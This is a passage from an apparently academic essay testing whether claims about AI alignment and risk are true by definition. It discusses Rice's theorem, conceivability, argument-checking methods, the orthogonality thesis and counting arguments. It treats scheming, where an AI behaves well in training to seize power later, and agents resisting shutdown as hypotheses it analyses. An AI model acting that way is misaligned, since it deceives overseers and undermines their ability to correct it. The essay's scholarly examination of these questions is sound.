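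A recent result about AI needs the same check. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) study a game between an attacker and a defender, who have limited information or computing power, and a less constrained AI that gives advice. They prove that giving public advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental tradeoff. The game seems a fair model of a chatbot that anybody can ask about computer security. It fits less well if a company vets its customers and gives some advice only to hospitals and banks, because that advice isn't public. The proof would still be sound, but the company would need a different theorem. Theorems about utility and power, discussed later, also depend on application premises.

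### What undecidability rules out

No program can read the code of an arbitrary AI and always report correctly whether the AI is aligned. This is the theorem people cite most often to show that AI alignment is impossible, and *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why it holds.

Suppose there is a *judge*, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. An AI counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Suppose there is also a *verifier*, a program that reads any AI's code and always correctly reports "aligned" or "misaligned". Someone could then write an AI that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the AI's own code. If the verifier reports "aligned", the AI prints something the judge rejects. If it reports "misaligned", the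 AI prints only outputs the judge accepts. The verifier is wrong about this AI either way, so no verifier can be right about every AI.

This is a special case of *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program does rather than on what its code looks like. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Computer scientists call such questions *undecidable*.

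The theorem says that no single procedure works for every program. It is easy to misread this as saying that for every program, no procedure works, which is false. For example, if the judge accepts "hello" as a reply to anything, a program that always prints "hello" and stops can be proved aligned in one line. Melo and colleagues stress this point themselves, calling "arbitrary" the key word in their result. They conclude that engineers should build AI systems to be provably aligned from the start. One method is to begin with components that have proofs and combine them only in ways that preserve the property. Another is to attach the judge to the AI as a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one.

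The filter works only as well as the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing a judge that captures human values would be the main difficulty in practice, and they assume such a judge in their proof. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when programmers run a language model in a loop as an agent, because the judge checks each output only in isolation.

The paper's title also overstates what halting achieves. Melo and colleagues write that making sure AI systems halt, meaning that they eventually finish, also makes their alignment decidable, but halting alone is not enough. For any program X, we can write a second program that takes a number, runs X for that many steps and then stops. It prints "hello" if X is still running and an insult if X has finished. This second program halts on every input, but it is aligned only if X never finishes. If a procedure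 could check the alignment of every program that always halts, we could use it to find out whether any given X ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

The case that Melo and colleagues work through also requires inputs to have a fixed length. If an input has L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. For a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues note that a decidable question can still be hopeless in practice. Even a check that finishes may find that the system is misaligned.

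Rice's theorem also assumes computers with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this does little to solve the verification problem. A checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long. However, no procedure can certify a safety property across all finite systems. The paper correctly adds that undecidability does not imply that systems which rewrite themselves are unsafe.

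Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system would be narrow rather than general. The claim about narrowness is a matter of definition. The paper treats a system that has stopped changing as "by definition, a system that has ceased to be general", so a fixed AI that could do every human job would count as narrow. The claim about certificates doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose that the only unsafe output is the number 100, and that each day a program rewrites itself to add one to whatever it prints. The program will be unsafe tomorrow if it prints 99 today, but if it prints 101 today, anyone can prove that it will never be unsafe, even though it will never stop changing.

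Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and claim "a mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment". Their argument starts from the undecidability of whether anyone can control AI agents. To apply this result, they also need the premise that any artificial general intelligence must be computationally universal, or able in principle to carry out any computation. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, states this premise explicitly. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant it. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish, yet programmers routinely write programs that they can prove will finish. Undecidability does rule out "full alignment" if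 that means a general method that guarantees alignment for any system, but it does not show that any particular machine will have bad aims.

### Conceivability as evidence of possibility

A claim is not necessary if it is false in at least one possible world. We can't observe other possible worlds, so philosophers often judge what is possible by what they can conceive. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the well-known example of a human-like creature without consciousness. David Chalmers has argued that such creatures are possible, even if none exist, because we can coherently conceive of them.

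The main objection comes from cases like Kripke's example of gold. Before chemists investigated gold, people could have conceived of it having atomic number 78, and reasoning alone would not have exposed a contradiction. Yet if Kripke is right, gold could not have had that number. So conceiving of something doesn't seem to guarantee that it is possible.

Chalmers replies that those people would have conceived of a real possibility and described it wrongly. There is a possible world in which the shiny yellow metal in people's rings has atomic number 78. If our world had turned out to be like that, the sentence "gold has atomic number 78" would have been true. Since it did not, the correct description of that other world is that its people wear rings that aren't gold. On this view, conceivability is a good guide to which worlds are possible, but we may need chemistry to describe them correctly.

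Critics doubt that this reply covers all of Kripke's examples, and it seems even less suited to mathematics. Mathematicians can apparently conceive both that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true and that it is false. On the usual view, it is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so one of these is impossible. Chalmers denies that such examples are genuine. One could defend him by saying that a perfect reasoner could settle the question, so the false answer only seems conceivable to people who haven't thought hard enough. That may well be right, but it makes conceivability a much less useful guide for ordinary reasoners, who may think they can conceive of something impossible, such as the discovery of a largest prime number.

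Many people can conceive of a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips. This is good evidence against the claim that a superintelligence is benevolent by definition, because they can describe the machine without misusing any words. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the nature of intelligence rules out such goals, because we may be picturing the machine only from the outside, and filling in the details might show that it could not work. It is hardly evidence at all about what the laws of nature allow, since people can easily conceive of spaceships that travel faster than light. It also doesn't help predict what companies will actually build, since a superintelligence that is kind to everybody is just as easy to conceive.

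## How to test whether a claim is true by definition

One way to check whether benevolence is part of what "superintelligence" means is to picture a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips. Any single check can give the wrong answer, so five others are worth using as well. We can illustrate them with an invented argument: destroying a civilisation would be stupid, a superintelligence is by definition not stupid, and therefore a superintelligence would never destroy a civilisation.

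### Replace the word with its definition

If a conclusion follows from a definition, it should still follow when we replace the word with its definition, because the swap removes only the word's associations. Suppose the speaker defines a superintelligence as an AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. Then the second premise holds if "stupid" means "showing a lack of cognitive ability". But the first premise becomes the claim that destroying a civilisation shows a lack of cognitive ability. The Mongol army that sacked Baghdad in 1258 is a counterexample, since it had some of the best siege engineers of its time. The premise sounded true only because "stupid" can also mean "senseless" or "terrible".

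In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers turns this kind of replacement into a method for dealing with disagreements. One example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and some onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, since the squirrel always faces him. Once the onlookers distinguish these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

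In Chalmers's method, both sides stop using the disputed word. They then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, their disagreement is real and the sentence states it more clearly. Otherwise, they were probably arguing about the word.

When two sides define a word differently, they can label the two meanings. Let intelligence₁ be skill at achieving goals, and intelligence₂ be that skill together with good judgment about which goals to have. An optimist and a pessimist may then find that they disagree about the effects of training, specifically whether training a machine to have a great deal of intelligence₁ will also give it intelligence₂. If they agree on all such questions and still argue over which one is *really* intelligence, Chalmers thinks the answer matters very little.

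Yudkowsky gives similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, which is named after a party game where players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert thinks a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound and Barry thinks it doesn't, but Albert means acoustic vibrations and Barry means an experience of hearing. The method can also expose a false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe it without words like "computers" or "think". He also warns that replacing a word with a synonym, such as "intelligent" with "smart", changes nothing.

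The method fails for words so basic that no other words can replace them. Chalmers imagines a Kantian and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, arguing about whether an act is right. If they give up "right", they will use "ought", and if they give up every moral word, they may have no way to state their disagreement. That wouldn't show that they were only arguing about words. Chalmers calls such words *bedrock* and thinks they are rare. "Intelligent" doesn't seem to be one of them, since people can describe what a machine can do and what it aims at without using the word.

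A dispute about a word can also have practical consequences. If a law banned superintelligence, courts would have to decide which machines the word covers, as they already decide what counts as murder.

### List the other premises

People who argue from a definition often leave some of their premises unstated. A pessimist might argue that an agent is something that pursues goals, that nothing can pursue goals after it is switched off, and that any AI agent will therefore resist being switched off. We can test this argument by looking for ways to accept both stated premises and still deny the conclusion.

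An agent could fit the stated definition and still not resist being shut down. It might not know that anybody is about to switch it off, or it might be unable to prevent it. It might already have achieved its goal, such as finishing a translation by five o'clock. It might also want to shut down whenever its users ask. The argument therefore has to assume that the agent foresees the shutdown, that it can prevent it, that staying on would serve its goals, and that it wants nothing else more. None of these assumptions is part of the definition. They may all be true of some future systems, but we would need evidence to know.

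Someone testing an argument can ask for too many premises. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for a fourth, that if the first *three* are true, the conclusion is true, and this can go on forever. The argument was already complete, and the tortoise was refusing to reason. A premise is worth listing only if somebody could deny it while reasoning correctly. Filling a real gap with "if it is an agent, it will resist" doesn't help either, because that only restates the claim that needed support.

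### Describe a case that fits the definition but not the conclusion

If we can coherently describe an exception to a claim, the claim is not true by definition, even if no exception exists. Nobody can describe a married bachelor without misusing a word, but Europeans who had only seen white swans could still have described a black one. The claim that all swans are white was therefore not true by definition, and Europeans were surprised to learn from the black swans of Australia that it was false.

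To test whether a claim about AI is true by definition, we describe a machine that meets every condition in the definition, add that the conclusion is false, and check whether the description contradicts itself. Suppose a machine is better than the best human scientists, generals and diplomats at their own work, and uses these abilities to wipe out everybody outside the small country whose dictator built it. The machine fits the invented argument's definition of a superintelligence, and it has destroyed civilisations. The description doesn't contradict itself the way "married bachelor" does, so the argument's conclusion isn't true by definition.

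A description can sound coherent and still contain a contradiction. In a well-known puzzle, one of the men in a village is a barber who shaves all the village men who don't shave themselves, and no others. Most people can picture this barber until somebody asks who shaves him. He can't shave himself, because he shaves only men who don't, but if he doesn't shave himself, he is one of the men he must shave. Descriptions of perfectly rational or all-knowing machines could hide similar problems, so it helps to spell out those descriptions in more detail than seems necessary.

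The opposite mistake is to assume a claim is true by definition because we can't think of an exception, as a physicist might once have done with the old formula for kinetic energy.

### Watch what happens to the claim when a counterexample appears

A speaker's reaction to a real exception can show what kind of claim they were making. Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* quotes a story about this by the philosopher Antony Flew. A patriotic Scotsman reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, in England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about the even more scandalous behaviour of Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen, and declares that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

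The Scotsman's first claim was false, but it was about people from Scotland. His second can't be refuted, but only because he has stopped counting people like MacSporran as true Scotsmen. Similarly, Fallacy Files points out that "all true swans are white" is no more informative than "all white swans are white" if the speaker excludes black swans for being black. A more serious example is the statement in the Alcoholics Anonymous handbook that no real alcoholic ever recovers control. If recovering control proves that somebody was never a real alcoholic, then nobody can be sure that a living drinker is one, because the drinker might still recover control.

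It is best to ask about counterexamples before any appear. If someone claims that a superintelligence would behave well, we can ask what they would call a machine that passed every test of ability and then behaved terribly. If they would still call it a superintelligence, they are making a prediction that could fail. Otherwise they are using a definition, and they should withdraw any reassurance they have offered about machines that merely pass the tests. Similarly, a pessimist who responds to an obedient system by saying it was never a real agent has to withdraw any warnings they have given about systems like it.

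Sometimes, though, it is right to exclude the counterexample. In a dialogue from the blog Love of All Wisdom (2014), one speaker says that all fish breathe through gills and not lungs, and another objects that whales are fish with lungs. The first replies that whales aren't truly fish. This has the same form as the Scotsman's reply, but biologists have good reasons to exclude whales that don't depend on the claim about gills. Whales are warm-blooded, suckle their young and descend from land mammals. The first speaker was therefore right to exclude whales, but the claim is still false because African lungfish are fish that breathe mainly with lungs.

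Anderson (2017) also argues in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?* that the move is not always fallacious, partly because some conversations are about how to classify things. If researchers found independent reasons to divide capable machines into two kinds, it might be reasonable to reserve "intelligent" for one of them.

### Check whether the word changes its meaning

Sometimes a speaker uses a word in one sense to defend a claim and in another to apply it, without openly redefining anything. In his polemical paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel compares some doctrines of this kind to a medieval castle. The *motte* was a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The *bailey* was the pleasant land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. People preferred to live in the bailey and retreated to the motte when attacked. In an argument,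 the bailey is an exciting claim that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dull one that is easy to defend.

Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives the example of the claim that reality is socially constructed. This could mean that people from different cultures might call the same bluish-green shade blue or green, which is true and not very surprising. It could also mean that the distance to the moon depends on our culture, which would be much more surprising.

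To expose the switch, Shackel takes a passage in which Michel Foucault makes dramatic claims about truth and replaces the word "truth" throughout with Foucault's own definition, a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. The claims then become rather ordinary remarks about institutions.

For a claim about AI, we can write down what a word has to mean for the defence to work and what it has to mean for the conclusion to matter. The AI that cares slightly too much about green tea shows why this matters for the word "misaligned". "An intelligent machine takes consequences into account" is easy to defend if it means that the machine predicts them, but it is reassuring only if the machine also cares about the people who suffer them.

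Words that express praise or blame need particular care. In 1938 Charles Stevenson described what he called *persuasive definitions*, which change what a word describes but keep its emotional force. *Definition (4)*, from the French national research centre CNRS, recounts his example of two people discussing a friend. One lists gaps in the friend's education and conversation, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other describes his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and concludes that he has far deeper culture than many of us. They may agree on all the facts, but the second uses the compliment for different qualities. "Intelligent" is also a compliment, and "power-seeking" is usually an insult, so redefining either can change how people feel about a machine without telling them anything new about it.

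It is easy to accuse people of this unfairly, especially when one person makes the modest claim and another makes the exciting one. Shackel replied to this worry on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, explaining that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, rather than a single bad argument, so critics can fairly raise it against anyone who declares that they hold the doctrine. This seems right for a school of thought with a shared creed. But neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't have such a creed, so a careful researcher is not answerable for everything a less careful columnist writes. A person can also honestly hold both a modest claim and an exciting one and argue for each separately, as Carlsmith does with the claim that power is useful and the prediction that AI systems will seek it.

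### State the application premise and ask for evidence

An argument can pass all these tests and still imply nothing about any real machine, because a definition only supports conclusions about things that fit it. We therefore need to state the application premise separately and as specifically as possible, such as "The most capable AI systems on sale in 2030 will be agents in the sense defined above." Then we can ask what evidence supports it.

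It must be possible to get this evidence without checking the conclusion first. The student in Yudkowsky's parable couldn't do that, because he had to see whether the hemlock killed Socrates before he could tell whether Socrates was a man.

Not every argument needs an application premise. Someone who claims only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is *possible* doesn't have to show that anybody is building one. When an argument does need the premise, the evidence may have to be indirect, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet. Engineers similarly test a bridge's materials to judge whether it will hold before they build it.

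### An example from biology

Critics of Darwin's theory have complained that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology, because biologists can tell which organisms are fittest only by seeing which survive. Few biologists or philosophers now think this objection refutes the theory, and all six tests help to show why.

An imaginary island has 100 green beetles and 100 brown ones. Each beetle that survives to breed leaves two young of its own colour and then dies. A year later there are 120 green beetles and 80 brown ones. If "fitter" just means "leaving more offspring", the green beetles are fitter because 120 is more than 80. Replacing "fitter" with that definition turns "the fitter beetles left more offspring" into "the beetles that left more offspring left more offspring", so the critics are right that this sentence is true by definition.

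Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a *propensity*, a disposition to leave a certain number of offspring in a particular environment. Solubility is a disposition too. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water, and if it does dissolve, that is evidence that it was soluble. Similarly, survival is evidence of fitness but doesn't define it.

Suppose birds see brown beetles more easily than green ones against the island's leaves, so a green beetle has a 60% chance of surviving to breed and a brown one has a 40% chance. Each survivor leaves two young, so the expected number of offspring is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for a green beetle and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for a brown one. If "fitness" means this expected number, it is no longer true by definition that the fitter beetles leave more offspring.

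We can easily describe a case in which they don't. If there is one beetle of each colour, and the fate of one doesn't affect the other, the chance that the green one dies and the brown one survives is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. With 100 of each colour, the chance that more brown beetles than green ones survive is below one in 500 but not zero.

A biologist needs more premises to predict what will happen to the population. The young must inherit their parents' colour, the survival chances must stay the same from year to year, and there must be enough beetles for chance to have little effect on the totals. The expected numbers are then as follows.

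| Year | Green | Brown | Green share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 2 | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| 3 | 173 | 51 | 77% |

If the survival chances were 55% and 45% instead, the green share after three years would be only about 65%. Evolving Thoughts, a blog that discusses the tautology charge, makes the general point that people start to get predictions from the principle when they put figures into it. The application premise is that these beetles have these chances of survival. Biologists could test it by releasing marked beetles on one hillside, counting the survivors and using the results to predict what will happen on another.

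Now suppose that the brown beetles multiply instead. A biologist who says the brown beetles must have been fitter just because they multiplied has gone back to the empty definition. Suspecting that the birds have changed their habits, and then checking, avoids this mistake. Blaming bad luck is also reasonable once, but hardly two years in a row.

A biologist could still switch between the two meanings by defending the principle with the propensity definition and then explaining the spread of green beetles by saying only that they left more young. Even the propensity doesn't explain much by itself. *Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. On the island, the explanation is that the birds can see brown beetles more easily.

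Philosophers still disagree about what fitness is. It can't be exactly the expected number of offspring in one year. Suppose one kind of beetle averages 3 young in wet years and 0.2 in dry years, while another averages 1.1 every year. If wet and dry years alternate, the first kind has the higher average, 1.6. But 100 beetles of the first kind become 300 and then 60, while 100 of the second kind become 110 and then 121. *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* rejects the propensity view for traits, because two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness even if only one of them helps. If green wings and clumsy feet always occurred together, for example, they would be equally fit. These problems don't revive the tautology charge, because biologists could answer it with any definition that didn't make the principle empty, and improve that definition later.

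Darwin's theory has something close to a tautology at its core. If young beetles inherit their parents' colour, it follows by arithmetic that the colour with more offspring per beetle will make up a growing share of the population. But Darwin also claimed that organisms vary, that they inherit many of their differences and that some of these differences affect survival, and he needed evidence for each of these claims. Biologists can use the arithmetic to work out what to measure, but they can't be as certain of their claims about any particular island.

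A theory about AI can be based on a definition and still make predictions that could turn out to be false. Showing that predictions of AI catastrophe rely on a definition is therefore not enough to show that they are unfalsifiable.

### Whether the tests need a sharp line

Most of these tests don't assume a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, so they don't conflict with Quine's argument that nobody had managed to draw one. When we replace a word with a definition that the speaker has just stipulated, we rely only on abbreviation, which Quine accepted. We need logic to find missing premises and observation to find out whether a machine fits a definition, but neither requires a theory of meaning.

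Chalmers argues that some disputes could be verbal even if no sentence were analytic, because whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If the onlookers agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, their argument about whether the man went round the squirrel is only about words. If they agree that he went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, they have a real disagreement about the same sentence. Similarly, if two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and everything else, they can tell without an exact definition of "car" that any disagreement about whether it is a car is only verbal.

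Two of the tests depend on judgments about meaning. When we describe a strange case, we have to judge whether we are misusing a word, and when a speaker responds to a counterexample, we have to judge whether they have changed their belief or what they mean by the word. These judgments are easy for "bachelor", but for "intelligence" there may be no right answer. This uncertainty doesn't support calling a claim true by definition. If competent speakers think carefully and still can't agree on whether a brilliant, murderous machine would be intelligent, then understanding the words is not enough to show that intelligent machines don't murder people.

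## The orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reply to people who expect a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom pictures intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

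The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, but people on both sides often treat it as a forecast about the agents companies will build.

### What follows from the definition

Bostrom defines "intelligence" as "something like instrumental rationality", which covers skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition doesn't mention final goals, so it isn't contradictory to describe an agent that has all these skills and wants something horrible. "Every intelligent agent is kind" is therefore not true by definition in Bostrom's sense of "intelligent".

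The thesis needs more support than the definition of intelligence. A definition of "fast runner" doesn't mention size either, but it doesn't follow that an animal a mile long could run fast, because there might be no bones or muscles strong enough. Something outside the definition of intelligence might also connect it to goals. Bostrom therefore adds that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Chess programs make this plausible. A program that looks ahead and scores positions by how close they are to winning would need little more than a new scoring method to play the variant in which the aim is to lose all your pieces.

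Another way to support the thesis is to describe such agents. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines. The theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical specification of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it needs unlimited computing power.

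Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, interprets the thesis as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given combination of intelligence and goal. One example is enough for each combination, so a design that can't have a particular goal doesn't refute the thesis. For instance, it would be hard to make an agent like AIXI care about creating enormous diamonds, because its design lets it care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, but an agent with a different design might care about creating them.

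Arbital also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A mind can therefore work out which plan leads to the most paperclips, and the weak form is that some possible agent acts on the answer because it wants paperclips, without being paid. The strong form is that this agent need not be any more complicated, or any worse at planning, than we would be if the aliens paid us. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and the blind spot also made it a worse planner. The strong form therefore fits the Arbital article's description of the thesis as a claim about what is true in practice, "not true-by-definition".

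The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital adds an exception for goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. None of these exceptions rules out a superintelligence with terrible goals.

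The thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they choose. Nor does it imply that nobody can predict what an AI will want. If skilled designers give a system a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and a digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motives. The thesis is also as compatible with kind superintelligences as with cruel ones. Bostrom does say that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which makes some goals more likely than others.

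Bostrom deliberately writes about intelligence rather than rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains, except for any pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have a tooth pulled without anaesthetic on Tuesday than have a slight headache on Wednesday, although he minds the pain as much as anybody when Tuesday comes. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man could still be intelligent. For example, he could compare dentists, predict how long the extraction will take and organise his diary perfectly.

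The objection that a fully rational being would give up on paperclips is therefore about something the thesis doesn't cover. This narrow scope protects the thesis from several philosophical objections, including the view that moral knowledge brings motivation with it, which the next section discusses, but it also makes the thesis less informative. If real machines could become good planners only by also acquiring whatever the man in Parfit's example lacks, Bostrom's thesis might still be true of possible agents, but it would be a poor guide to the ones people build.

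### Possibility, risk and independence

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is Bostrom's, that highly intelligent agents with terrible goals are possible. A stronger claim is that there is a serious chance somebody will build one. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so we can infer nothing about a system's goals from how intelligent it is. The two stronger claims are empirical, and neither follows from Bostrom's.

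The name encourages the confusion, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Human height and weight are correlated, even though almost any adult height can occur with almost any adult weight. Tall people are heavier on average, so knowing someone's height helps in guessing their weight.

The strongest claim also wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. If 99% of AI systems were kind at every level of intelligence, knowing a system's intelligence wouldn't help us predict whether it was kind, but a superintelligence would still very probably be kind. Even if more intelligent systems tended to be kinder, a single exception could be a disaster.

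It is hard to say how many people confuse these claims. In an informal poll in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both polls were tiny. Some people may also have read "no relationship" in the first as "neither strictly implies the other", which is close to what Bostrom meant. In the second, an early commenter called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing it.

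In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges finds the basic thesis roughly correct but accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and many of his readers of a motte and bailey, in which they announce that AI will almost certainly kill everybody and, when challenged, retreat to the claim that dangerous AI is possible. The accusation is fair against anyone who has no other support for the prediction, but less fair against Yudkowsky, who has other arguments. Gyges grants that one of them, from 2022, is better, though still of the same kind.

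### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a different objection. It summarises the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk in two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in them. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal that somebody has supplied. If so, the two premises together don't support the conclusion.

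Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they doubt that it is compatible with every goal, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder whether it was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

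Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs play Go far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work this out would be unable to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary.

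In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could think about any proposition a human can, but it needn't accept them all. For example, high intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go machine can consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If "utility" means progress towards its own goal, the sentence may be false. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can agree that the sentence is true without changing its plans, because it cares only about Go.

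Häggström also describes how reflection might leave a goal unchanged. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal, but it would switch if that led to more. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does.

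Häggström seems right that the argument doesn't depend on an ambiguity. Müller and Cannon take the thesis to mean that intelligence is unrelated to the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that an agent can reflect on a better goal without adopting it.

But part of Häggström's reply is true only by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover that ecosystems matter more and change its mind. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This follows from what Häggström means by a final goal, but it doesn't show that real machines will have final goals in that sense. He admits to "a bit of circularity". Humans don't seem to have such fixed goals, which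 he attributes to our confusion about what we want. Whether trained systems will have fixed goals like the maximiser's or changeable ones like a human's is an empirical question, and neither paper has evidence about it.

Even without any ambiguity, the two premises establish very little about the size of the risk. Häggström treats a risk as any probability above zero. He adds that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at roughly 10%. But he bases that figure on the arguments of a whole book, and the two premises alone don't imply it.

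### From possible goals to probable goals

Some writers try to get from possibility to probability by counting possible goals. They argue that only a tiny fraction of these goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI will probably have one of the others unless we have good reason to think otherwise. But the size of that fraction depends on how we count, as does the claim that almost all whole numbers have more than a hundred digits.

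*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random *chord*, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint lands on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
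- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to land in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. Likewise, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until we specify how to pick the goal. If we divide possible AIs into those that care about humans and those that don't, and give both groups equal weight, the chance of a caring AI is one in two. If we instead list caring about humans alongside 999 other goals and weight them all equally, the chance is one in a thousand. Neither calculation describes how a company trains a model.

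The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it plans to gain power later. Carlsmith set out the argument that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers that do well in training, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

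In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 practice problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 practice problems right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. By this reasoning, the network should have memorised its practice problems and failed on new ones, but it learned to add.

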